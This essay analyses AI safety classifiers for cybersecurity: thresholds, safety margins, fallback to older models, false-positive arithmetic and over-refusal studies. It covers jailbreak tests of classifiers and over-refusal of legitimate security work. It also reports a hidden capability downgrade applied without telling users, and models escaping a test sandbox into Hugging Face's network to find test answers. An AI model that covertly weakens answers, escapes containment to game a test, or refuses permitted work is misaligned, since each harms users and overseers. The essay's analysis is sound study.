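RSA, an older system, matters more here because the original time-lock puzzle uses RSA numbers, each the product of two large primes. Anyone who could factor such a number quickly could open the puzzle early. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume that RSA was affected too (quoted in Tsai, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, 2026). He soon told them instead to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, 2026). Those guidelines still accept RSA with long keys, and SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring.

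On the public evidence, the assumptions still hold. The theorems require only that some secure scheme of each kind exists, so breaking particular elliptic curves wouldn't refute them. Anthropic and OpenAI say that their findings don't affect the new post-quantum standards, which would provide public-key encryption even if the older systems were broken. Time-lock puzzles are the least certain of the three. They need a computation that nobody can shorten, even with many machines working at once, and a large enough quantum computer would break the RSA version.

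If an assumption failed, the proof that relies on it would lose its support, but that wouldn't show that a complete filter is possible. Fortnow makes the same point about results that relied on the exponential time hypothesis.

### From worst cases to ordinary requests

Neither paper measures how often a working filter fails or how much effort it takes to get past one. A filter could stop nearly all attackers in practice and still be incomplete in the sense of these proofs. The high success rate of Anthropic's new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report is compatible with every theorem above.

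The proofs also assume conditions that don't all apply to a company that trained its own model. Ball and colleagues study a model that its overseers don't trust and can't inspect, but such a company can examine its model's internals and pay for a stronger filter. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as capable as the model would itself need to be made safe, and that one might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is serious if the filter runs on every request, but less so if it runs only on the small share that look suspicious.

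In bug-fixing, a filter can fail even when nobody disguises a request, because the shop's developer and a thief can send identical ones. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the filter tell them apart. The provider needs information from outside the request, such as who is asking and what else they have done. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend access controls and user monitoring, which are ordinary tools of computer security.

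## Classifiers that block a margin of harmless requests

No filter can tell the shop's developer from a thief who types the same sentence, but a provider can choose whether to risk blocking more honest developers or letting more attackers through. A classifier gives each request a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which blocking starts. A lower threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more honest developers. Anthropic set a low threshold for Fable 5, knowing that it would block many requests that were probably harmless.

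### From the request to the block

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model's classifiers as an extension of its earlier work. Its researchers have published the design of classifiers that stop questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The steps would probably be much the same for the message about wrong invoices.

An input classifier reads the message first. It is a language model trained on examples labelled harmful or harmless, and it estimates the probability that the request is harmful. If the estimate is above a fixed threshold, the main model doesn't answer. A complaint about invoices would probably score close to 0, so the agent would start work.

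An output classifier then reads what the agent writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes one that produces a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. Each score predicts whether the whole answer will be harmful, based on the part written so far. The system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the threshold. The cutoff also depends on the surrounding software, and during testing a fault in that software let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

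In the shop's case, the output classifier's score would rise only when the agent's notes describe the missing check, so the classifier may stop the repair just before the agent writes the patch.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related training problem that arises because harmful and harmless conversations can begin with identical text. A classifier that has to predict the final verdict from the first word onward learns to score the shared opening at about one half. The researchers changed the training so that the classifier could score a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty, and they averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a block. This helps when the harmful part comes later and looks different, but a repair and the preparation for an attack can be the same up to and including the diagnosis.

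### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic named these systems after the constitution that their training starts from, a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For example, the rules might permit explanations of high-school chemistry but restrict the purification of certain chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers that fall under each rule. Other software paraphrases, translates and disguises them, and the classifier learns from the results and from ordinary harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues consider the rules about permitted content essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

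Their paper, from January 2025, covers two versions. One was a prototype that Anthropic built to be as hard to break as possible. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break it, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a subject. In over 3,000 estimated hours, no submission got all ten test questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, reports that the prototype also took a lot of computing power to run.

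For the improved version, the team wrote many more rules about permitted content and used a smaller model. They also chose new thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within preset limits on false positives, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations. In automated tests, the model refused over 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them.

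The January 2026 version replaces the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless when read without the request. On its own, this classifier used 50 percent more computing than the previous design, so Cunningham and colleagues put a check that needs much less, called a linear probe, in front of it. The probe computes a weighted sum of numbers that the main model already produces while it writes. It screens all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent to the full classifier. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether to block.

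| Version | Attempts to break it by hand | Refusals | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, January 2025 | Over 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Improved version, January 2025 | Automated tests only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |
| January 2026 | 1,736 hours | 0.05% of traffic | About 1% |

The saving in computing is large, but the improvement in refusals is less certain than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent reduction, from 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent. The older figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073 percent of traffic. Two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.036 and 0.038 percent,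 but needed much more computing.

We can't use any of these rates to predict how a cybersecurity classifier would perform. Most people never ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a weapons classifier seldom has to judge a hard case. Sharma and colleagues found the increase in false positives more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the full classifiers did. Errors are most common where honest work is close to the restricted subject. For finding software flaws, that work is programming, one of the main uses of these models.

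### A million coding sessions

The share of blocks that are mistakes depends on both how rare attackers are and how accurate the classifier is. As an illustration, suppose a provider handles a million coding sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

The classifier stops 95 malicious sessions and 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Of its 10,094 blocks, 95 are correct, or about 0.94 percent. The share is this low because there are almost ten thousand harmless sessions for every malicious one.

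In general, let *p* be the share of sessions that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of blocks that are correct = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

In this example, half of the blocks would be correct if the classifier wrongly flagged only 95 harmless sessions, or about one in 10,500. If it wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of harmless sessions, the rate at which the 2026 weapons classifier refused traffic, about five in six blocks would be mistakes.

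Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example. The other two rows show the same classifier with a higher and a lower threshold, and their rates are also invented.

| Threshold | Malicious sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 of 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95 of 100 | 9,999 (1%) | 0.94% |
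| Low | 99 of 100 | 49,995 (5%) | 0.20% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle stops 15 more malicious sessions and blocks about 600 more harmless sessions for each malicious one stopped. Lowering it from middle to low stops only four more malicious sessions and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones for each. Real classifiers have different numbers but usually the same pattern, because the last few attacks look most like ordinary work.

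A threshold can be reasonable even if few of the blocks are correct. In the middle row, the classifier blocks about 105 harmless sessions for each malicious one it stops. That may be acceptable if the attack would have shut down a hospital and each mistake delays a developer by a few minutes. It would be unacceptable if most of the malicious sessions came from amateurs looking for flaws that any free tool can find. But the provider can't reasonably ban everyone the classifier flags, because more than 99 in 100 of them have done nothing wrong.

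A two-stage design helps somewhat. Suppose a first check that uses little compute sent 5.5 percent of the million sessions to a second classifier, including all 100 malicious ones. One in 550 of those sessions would be malicious, instead of one in 10,000. But the harmless ones would be those the first check had flagged as suspicious, so the second classifier would probably make more mistakes on them than on average traffic.

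Looking at more than one session can also help, but it requires storing customers' data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread across many requests and to find false positives. Some customers objected, and in September 2026 the company announced a system that stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

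### The safety margin

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests that it blocks on purpose even though they are probably harmless. A request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe. In the example, a larger margin means a lower threshold. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than that of any earlier model. It expected this to frustrate users, but considered it an acceptable tradeoff for making the model's other abilities widely available.

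The margin also serves as a buffer against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier unlocks only the requests in the margin, which Anthropic believed were harmless. A more serious one would unlock a particular harmful behaviour, and the worst would unlock a whole class of them. On June 30, the company placed all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by then, including Amazon's, in the mildest group.

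The buffer idea assumes that each request has a fixed place on a line from safe to dangerous, as in Anthropic's diagrams. This is reasonable for some requests. A question about how encryption works is far from a request for ransomware, whoever asks. But the danger of a request to fix code depends on what is in the file. If the file had contained a harder flaw, Amazon's request could have gone beyond the margin without a better jailbreak.

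A provider can also block fewer harmless requests by improving the classifier rather than just moving its threshold. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's constitution to list benign uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions and education, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. The people closest to the restricted work therefore gained least, and security researchers and programmers could expect the same from a similar revision of a cybersecurity classifier.

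### Anthropic's four categories

After Fable's return in July 2026, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers should distinguish. It sorted activities by how useful they are to attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Intended treatment | Examples | Where programming work falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Block | Ransomware, hiding from security software, stealing data | Debugging malware |
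| High-risk dual use | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users | Authorised test attacks, exploit development | Finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find |
| Low-risk dual use | Often allow, but block a large share as a safety margin | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols for research | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find |
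| Benign use | Allow; any block is probably a false positive | Log analysis, installing patches, security education | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities |

Some activities on the prohibited list have legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading security software, for example, but Anthropic judged the potential harm too great. For high-risk dual use, it says legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and what authorisation they have. A classifier usually can't verify either from the text.

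The shop developer's session moves between risk categories. It starts as debugging, which is in the safest category. When the agent finds the missing ownership check, it has identified a vulnerability, which is low-risk dual use if other models could have done the same. The test that requests another customer's invoice resembles a simple exploit, and exploit development is high-risk. Anthropic does not specify which category applies when a benign task contains a step from a riskier one. If the category depends on the whole task, the classifier should allow everything the repair needs, but if each step is categorized separately, it should sometimes block a repair that is benign under the policy.

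The categories describe what Anthropic intended. The company warned that the classifiers' behaviour might change with feedback, and it changed its treatment of flaw-finding within two months.

### Blocking only "high-uplift" flaw-finding

The July policy classified vulnerability discovery by uplift, meaning how much Fable could help an attacker beyond what other tools already allowed. Anthropic meant to block only the "high-uplift" kind. The policy also blocked automated exploit writing.

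There are good reasons to block flaw-finding only where the model could give an attacker something new. If many models can find a flaw, blocking one of them inconveniences its users and barely hinders attackers. Security professionals have also long held that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic says the US government agrees. A ban on all flaw-finding would give up that benefit.

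But uplift depends on what other models can do, so the line moves even when Fable stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used Java software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

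The company with the strongest model therefore has the most to block, while a competitor a few months behind could adopt the same rule and block almost nothing. Each time a competitor catches up, the leading company should retrain its classifier to allow more, or it will keep blocking requests that no longer count as dangerous under its own policy.

Other companies' safeguards complicate the comparison further. Suppose two companies each have a model that can find a certain flaw, and each blocks the search because the public can't get another model to do it. Each block then helps justify the other. If one company relaxes its rule, or someone releases an equally skilled model for anyone to download, any remaining block loses most of its purpose. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether a model counts as able to find the flaw if it has the ability but refuses to use it.

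The rule is also hard to apply to a single request, because the classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. An output classifier can run after the model has written its diagnosis, but a diagnosis makes almost any flaw look easy to find. The invoice flaw is a missing comparison, which anyone who reads the explanation understands at once. In a program with millions of lines, an expert could take weeks to find the same flaw, yet the explanation would be the same length.

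The provider could directly test how hard a flaw is to find by giving the same code to weaker models. Anthropic did this for the Amazon report, but only for a handful of flaws it already knew about, in a review that lasted about two weeks. Doing it for every suspicious request would add far more overhead than the roughly 1 percent that Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers add. The result would also depend on how many attempts the weaker model gets. It might miss a flaw on its first attempt but find it on its twentieth, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as "easily".

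In September, Anthropic stopped using difficulty as the main test. *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new model could identify software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. The model's classifiers still redirect authorised test attacks, exploit writing and the search for flaws in binaries, the compiled form of programs that computers run and people can't easily read.

These lines are easier to apply because a classifier can usually detect whether it is given source code or a binary, and whether the user wants a flaw explained or exploited. The announcement doesn't explain the exception for binaries. One possible reason is that developers normally have the source code of their own programs, so a person who has only the binary is more likely to be studying somebody else's program. But defenders also examine binaries, for example to check software they have bought.

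The July rule doesn't easily explain the change. Anthropic found stronger cybersecurity capabilities in Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, than in any model it had released before. A stronger model should find more flaws that others miss, so the July rule would have required more blocking. Anthropic allowed the search for flaws anyway and called it defensive work. It appears to have concluded that the benefit to defenders outweighed the added help to attackers, or that the classifiers couldn't separate hard flaws from easy ones well enough to justify the false positives.

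The new rule also affects how to read the company's figures. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to the decision to allow flaw-finding, so the drop doesn't reflect improved accuracy alone. A request that the July policy meant to block could be allowed in September even if the classifier hadn't improved. Blocks appear to have fallen further since. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 percent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before.

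### Falling back to an older model

When classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead. At launch, Anthropic called this a far better experience than an outright refusal and said that more than 95 percent of sessions involved no fallback.

For bug-fixing, falling back to an older model lets the provider weaken flaw-finding without refusing the task. The older model takes over the whole repair, including any flaw-finding it requires, so the developer still gets her invoice bug fixed. If the classifier flagged her request by mistake, she gets the older model's fix, which may be no worse for a missing ownership check.

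Fallback also avoids the need to judge in advance how hard a flaw is to find. If Opus, the older model, can find roughly the same flaws as other public models, it will report the easy ones and miss the hard ones. The classifier therefore only has to detect that a request might involve flaw-finding, without predicting how hard the flaws in a file are to find. This is probably the closest a provider can come to the high-uplift rule in practice.

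Falling back to an older model works only if that model is weak in the restricted subject. For biology, Anthropic has used the newer Opus 5, which it considers less capable in that field than Fable. In its September benchmark runs, cybersecurity tasks still went to Opus 4.8. A provider that relies on fallback may therefore have to keep an old model running for each restricted subject, and replace it when the public baseline rises so that the fallback doesn't withhold more than the policy intends.

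Blocking harmless requests does the most harm to people with hard problems. According to Anthropic, Fable's lead over other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so developers lose the most when the classifier interrupts the long, complex work they chose Fable for. In testing, Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash in the investment firm Millennium's internal systems, which neither the firm's engineers nor any other model had been able to explain in several years. Crashes can be signs of a vulnerability, so a cautious classifier might well flag such a request. If an older model had then taken over, the firm would probably still not know the cause.

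Replacing the model can also make a negative result harder to interpret. If Opus reviews a file and finds nothing wrong, the file may be sound, or it may contain a flaw that Fable would have caught. After a refusal, the developer at least knows that the file hasn't been checked. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of this rerouting.

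Fallback isn't available everywhere either. In Anthropic's September benchmark runs, Opus completed most of the tasks that the safeguards interrupted, but on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models operate a computer, each interrupted task scored zero.

### Which users learned of the downgrade

A developer can allow for a weaker model only if she knows she is using one. From launch, Fable showed users a notice whenever a cybersecurity or biology request went to Opus 4.8. Users also see a notice when the classifier that Anthropic added after the Amazon report sends a request to Opus 4.8.

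Anthropic initially made an exception for requests involving frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models. Fable still answered these requests itself, but safeguards made its answers less useful without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's system card, a 319-page safety document, revealed this restriction. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

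AI researchers and developers objected within hours of the release on June 9, and some called the practice secret sabotage. By the next day, Anthropic had told Fortune it would make the restriction visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The restriction remained, but according to a statement that Willison quoted, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, as cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Programs that connect to the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal.

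Ordinary bug-fixing was therefore never subject to the hidden downgrade, although a developer repairing software for training large models might have been. Keeping a restriction secret gives some protection, because an attacker who sees a notice learns that the classifier detected something. Secrecy would be especially harmful for code repair, because a deliberately weakened patch can look finished and still leave the flaw in place, and a developer who trusts it may stop looking.

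## How much legitimate work is blocked

Outsiders can't tell how often a developer with an ordinary bug triggers a model's safeguards. Published block rates for Fable 5 at launch range from zero to nearly 100 percent, mostly because the people measuring them counted different things.

### Requests, sessions and tasks

To measure over-refusal, testers send a model requests that it ought to answer and count how many it declines. XSTest (2023) used 250 safe questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that are worded like dangerous ones. OR-Bench (2024) had AI models write such questions in bulk. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 (2024) measured a "false refusal rate" on harmless cybersecurity requests that sound like attacks. All three rely on artificial prompts, whereas a developer's request usually comes with files and an earlier conversation.

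These tests produce a rate per request. A rate per session is higher for the same classifier, because a session can contain many requests and one block is enough to count. If each request has a probability *q* of being blocked, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one block in a session of *n* requests is:

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *q* at 0.1 percent, this comes to 4.9 percent for a session of 50 requests and 18 percent for a session of 200. Real blocks probably cluster, because a session that stays on one suspicious-looking file can trigger the classifier repeatedly. The same number of blocks then affects fewer sessions.

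A block rate can also cover security tasks alone. Suppose 2 percent of a provider's sessions involve security work, and the classifier blocks all of those and nothing else. The provider can truthfully report that it blocks 2 percent of sessions, but the rate for security tasks is 100 percent, and a security team couldn't use the model for its work.

### Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure covers blocks related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. It counts both correct and mistaken blocks, but most were probably mistaken if attackers are nearly as rare as in the earlier example of a million coding sessions.

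Outside testers measured higher block rates on their own tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in The Batch newsletter, collected results from several of them, including the testing companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by seconds0, describes a small experiment with 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so Fable's blocks came from its safeguards, not a fault in the test.

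| Source of the figure | Unit | Blocked or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions, all subjects | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of useful work | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| seconds0 | Exam questions, eight subjects | 36% |
| seconds0 | Exam questions on computer security only | 0 of 15 |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

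The last two rows look contradictory. The 15 questions came from a multiple-choice exam, and seconds0 suggests that the classifier may react to code and practical tasks rather than to security concepts. That would be sensible, since Anthropic isn't trying to withhold knowledge of the concepts. But the sample is very small. Even if the classifier blocked 18 percent of such questions, all 15 would get through about one time in 20.

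Vals AI's scores also show how an average can hide a block on a whole field. The company scored Fable once with Opus's answers in place of refusals and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 to 55.56 percent, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

None of these figures covers ordinary bug-fixing. The closest is the 100 percent fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming test, shown in a chart in The Batch's article. The article doesn't explain the rate, so it would be rash to generalise from it to everyday programming, but some coding work evidently never reached Fable.

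Counting the blocks took some effort because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, recorded switches from Fable to Opus in a separate log and not in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A company that runs coding agents unattended would have to do the same to learn its own block rate.

### Requests from a student defence competition

The most detailed study of security work, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, 2026), tested three older models, all from 2024. It measured how often they refused 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 percent of the requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2 percent and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6 percent, for an average of 12.2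 percent.

The rates varied much more between tasks. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack), 34.3 percent about analysing malware, 22.7 percent about assessing vulnerabilities and 18.9 percent about responding to incidents. They refused none of the requests about analysing logs, which use few words associated with attacks.

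Models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2 percent of the rest. The first group may also have asked for riskier things, because the comparison covers all requests with such words and all those without. Campbell and colleagues nevertheless call the two groups semantically equivalent. A further analysis suggests that the models were not simply reacting to keywords and probably refused requests that resembled harmful ones as a whole. The researchers trained one classifier to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each request's meaning, and another from the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation. The first scored 0.827 and the second 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

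Models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, against 11.6 percent of requests without such a claim. When the researchers had the requests rewritten to leave out the claim, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. They suggest that the claim marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat it as a warning sign because attackers make it too. A stated good purpose is a weak reason to comply, as Irregular's work on refusal policies also found, but here stating one seems to have led to more refusals for honest users.

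Some of these results are based on few requests. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained attack words and only about 130 mentioned authorisation. The highest rate in the study, 50 percent for requests with both, appears to come from about ten requests. Campbell and colleagues don't report sending the unchanged requests a second time, so chance may explain part of the drop after rewriting.

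The overall rate is probably too high as well. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm, so a full answer with a warning could count as a refusal. In a check of 200 responses, this method flagged 50 percent as refusals, while human readers flagged 35 percent. The check can't be used to correct the overall rate, because the method flagged only 12.2 percent of the full set, so the sample isn't typical of it.

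Campbell and colleagues treat every request as legitimate because it came from a sanctioned contest. One student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team. The purpose was honest, but the text of the request alone gave some reason for caution. The 12.2 percent therefore includes both careless refusals and refusals that any policy based only on text might produce.

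The study is a weak guide to how often Fable blocks people, because the 2024 models relied on trained refusals and Fable adds separate classifiers with a wide safety margin. Its point about agents still applies. A person who is refused can reword the request or do the work by hand, but an agent halfway through securing a system may fail without anyone noticing, and may even report that it has finished. seconds0 describes a similar problem, in which one blocked request returns an error that stops a larger multi-agent job.

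### Later versions of Fable

Anthropic has since run a test that is closer to bug-fixing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes sampling cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and using an AI grader to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as secure coding and patching already identified vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two less restricted models.

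This is better evidence than invented questions because the sessions were real. But the sample started from traffic that already looked related to cybersecurity, so it would leave out many sessions like the shop developer's, which began as a complaint about invoices. The grader also applied Anthropic's own policy, so the company can use the test to check whether its classifier follows that policy, but not whether the policy blocks the right requests.

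Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec reports that in early testing it had about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, about 40 percent fewer biology blocks, and about 55 percent fewer blocks overall. If nearly all blocks were in those two subjects, these figures imply that roughly three in four of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. The remaining blocks would then have mostly affected programmers and security workers.

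This reduction came on top of the roughly 60 percent drop in cybersecurity interventions that some users could see with Fable 5.1. A user who got both reductions in full would have gone from 100 blocks to about 16 for the same work, though not all of that drop came from better accuracy.

But a percentage reduction doesn't show how many blocks remain. A 60 percent reduction could take a developer from a block in every second session to one in every fifth, or from one in 1,000 to one in 2,500. Anthropic has not published the block rate for coding sessions alone. It tested Fable 5.2 in Claude Code, its chat service and its general work tool, Cowork, but the published reductions combine all three. It also hasn't published what share of blocks in actual use were mistakes, or how much the classifier it added after the Amazon report increased blocks in routine debugging.

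The coding rate would be the most useful of these numbers for judging how much blocking affects ordinary developers, and Anthropic could probably calculate it. It would need a breakdown by task, because a large number of sessions that build web pages could hide the rate for sessions that repair login systems.

### What practitioners report

Without those figures, much of the evidence about daily work comes from people who were blocked. Their accounts can show that legitimate work gets blocked and with what consequences, but not how often, because people who were never blocked had little reason to write about it.

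One case closely matches the invoice example. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an angry blog post from November, an engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy ways to improve the security of a product he was working on. It found a simple oversight that could be fixed by changing one line, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped it. He objected to Anthropic's exemption for verified users, which would have required him to wait several days and show an identity document. He instead used open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, which he says confirmed the flaw, fixed it and checked the repair.

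By then he had already learned about the flaw from the model, so the block didn't withhold the information an attacker would want. He could probably have changed the line himself. He mainly lost help with confirming the flaw and testing the patch, the steps that most resemble an attack.

The block looks like a false positive under the rules Anthropic announced in September, which allow finding flaws in source code and treat repairing identified flaws as benign. But the post doesn't name the Claude model or reproduce the session, so the classifier may have reacted to something else, such as an attempt to demonstrate the flaw. The engineer says he had been blocked before. He also checks whether published attack code would work against his services, and found that even the older model Claude offered as a substitute tried to stop him from doing so.

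Bianco (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group, Talos, describes higher stakes for teams that respond to attacks as they happen in *The safety penalty*. When a model refuses to untangle a piece of malware or explain an exploit, an analyst has to do it by hand, and the attacker gains time. Bianco gives no refusal rate, but he advises organisations to record how often their models refuse, which suggests that many don't yet know.

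Bianco's main example is the response to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could turn vulnerabilities into exploits, with their safety filters off. The models broke out of their closed test environment and into Hugging Face's network to look for the answers to the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that US models' guardrails hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the attack, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Bianco says the switch delayed the response but doesn't say by how long.

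Katie Moussouris had predicted that a fix for the Amazon bypass would hurt defenders. After Fable returned, she argued in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, so a classifier that flags them more often directly weakens security. She expects that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos. Her evidence for the harm is Anthropic's own admission about debugging, which gave no figures.

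Jaya Baloo, the security chief of the company Aisle, also thinks that smaller organisations lose most. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she argues that large companies can make up for a restricted model with more staff, but small ones lack the staff and so need the model. Much widely used software depends on small teams, so restrictions that hurt them could also hurt everyone who uses it. This is plausible, but Baloo bases it on experience and gives no data on how restrictions have affected small teams.

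Baloo also makes the best argument for restrictions of any of these critics. She says restrictions may not stop a skilled government team, but they can slow the spread of attack techniques and reduce the number of people able to use them quickly. She still rejects them because she believes they hinder defenders more than attackers. Nobody has measured both effects on the same scale, so that comparison is a matter of opinion.

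### A temporary price for wide release

Anthropic agrees that it blocks legitimate work, and defends this as a deliberate tradeoff that lets the public use the model at all. It also presented the blocking as temporary, saying at launch that it was working to reduce false positives as fast as it could.

The defence depends on what Anthropic would have done without these safeguards. If it would have kept Fable from the public, a developer whose request goes to Opus 4.8 gets roughly what she would have had anyway, and every request Fable answers is a gain. Compared with an unrestricted Fable, though, she loses the stronger model's help. On the tasks in Agents' Last Exam that Fable completed by itself, it passed 22.8 percent, compared with 15.8 percent for Opus. A developer wrongly blocked on a similar task would lose roughly that difference.

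The first comparison is fair to Anthropic's decision to release, but it leaves out some drawbacks. Programs that connect to Fable directly could get a refusal instead of an answer from Opus unless their developers had turned on the fallback. Switching models halfway through a task can also be worse than using one throughout, and a team that planned its work around Fable can't easily tell in advance which parts Fable will be able to do.

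The blocking of legitimate work may be temporary. Blocks fell with Fable 5.1 and again with Fable 5.2, and Anthropic says the newest safeguards are as robust as the previous ones. But Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 was better at cybersecurity. The next large gain in ability could justify another wide margin, and each time developers would have more legitimate work blocked for a while. Fable 5.2 is a counterexample so far, since its blocks fell while the underlying model got better at finding flaws.

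In Anthropic's tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. According to teiss, a security news site, AI companies are wary of relaxing their safeguards because attackers in recent AI-assisted breaches persuaded models that they were doing defensive work.

### Do blocked defenders turn to open-weight models?

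Some blocked users switch to another model, but nobody appears to have counted them. Hugging Face and the engineer behind ./techtipsy both moved to a GLM model after a block, and both say it did the blocked work. The users of Joseph Perla's routing company wanted to rely less on Claude, but Axios didn't report how many had switched.

Hugging Face is not typical. Its business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the equipment and skills to switch models during an emergency. Bianco thinks most organisations could not have done the same. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in such models. According to teiss, its co-founder Clement Delangue responded to the incident by calling for defenders everywhere to have "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones".

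The growing use of open-weight models is weak evidence too, because companies also choose them for other reasons. teiss reports that GLM-5.2 was gaining users in Silicon Valley, with coding abilities close to those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and a lower price. A company that switches to save money looks the same in usage statistics as one that switches after a refusal. Bianco argues that the two reasons reinforce each other. Security teams used to put up with guardrails because the restricted models were much better, and he believes open-weight models have closed most of that gap.

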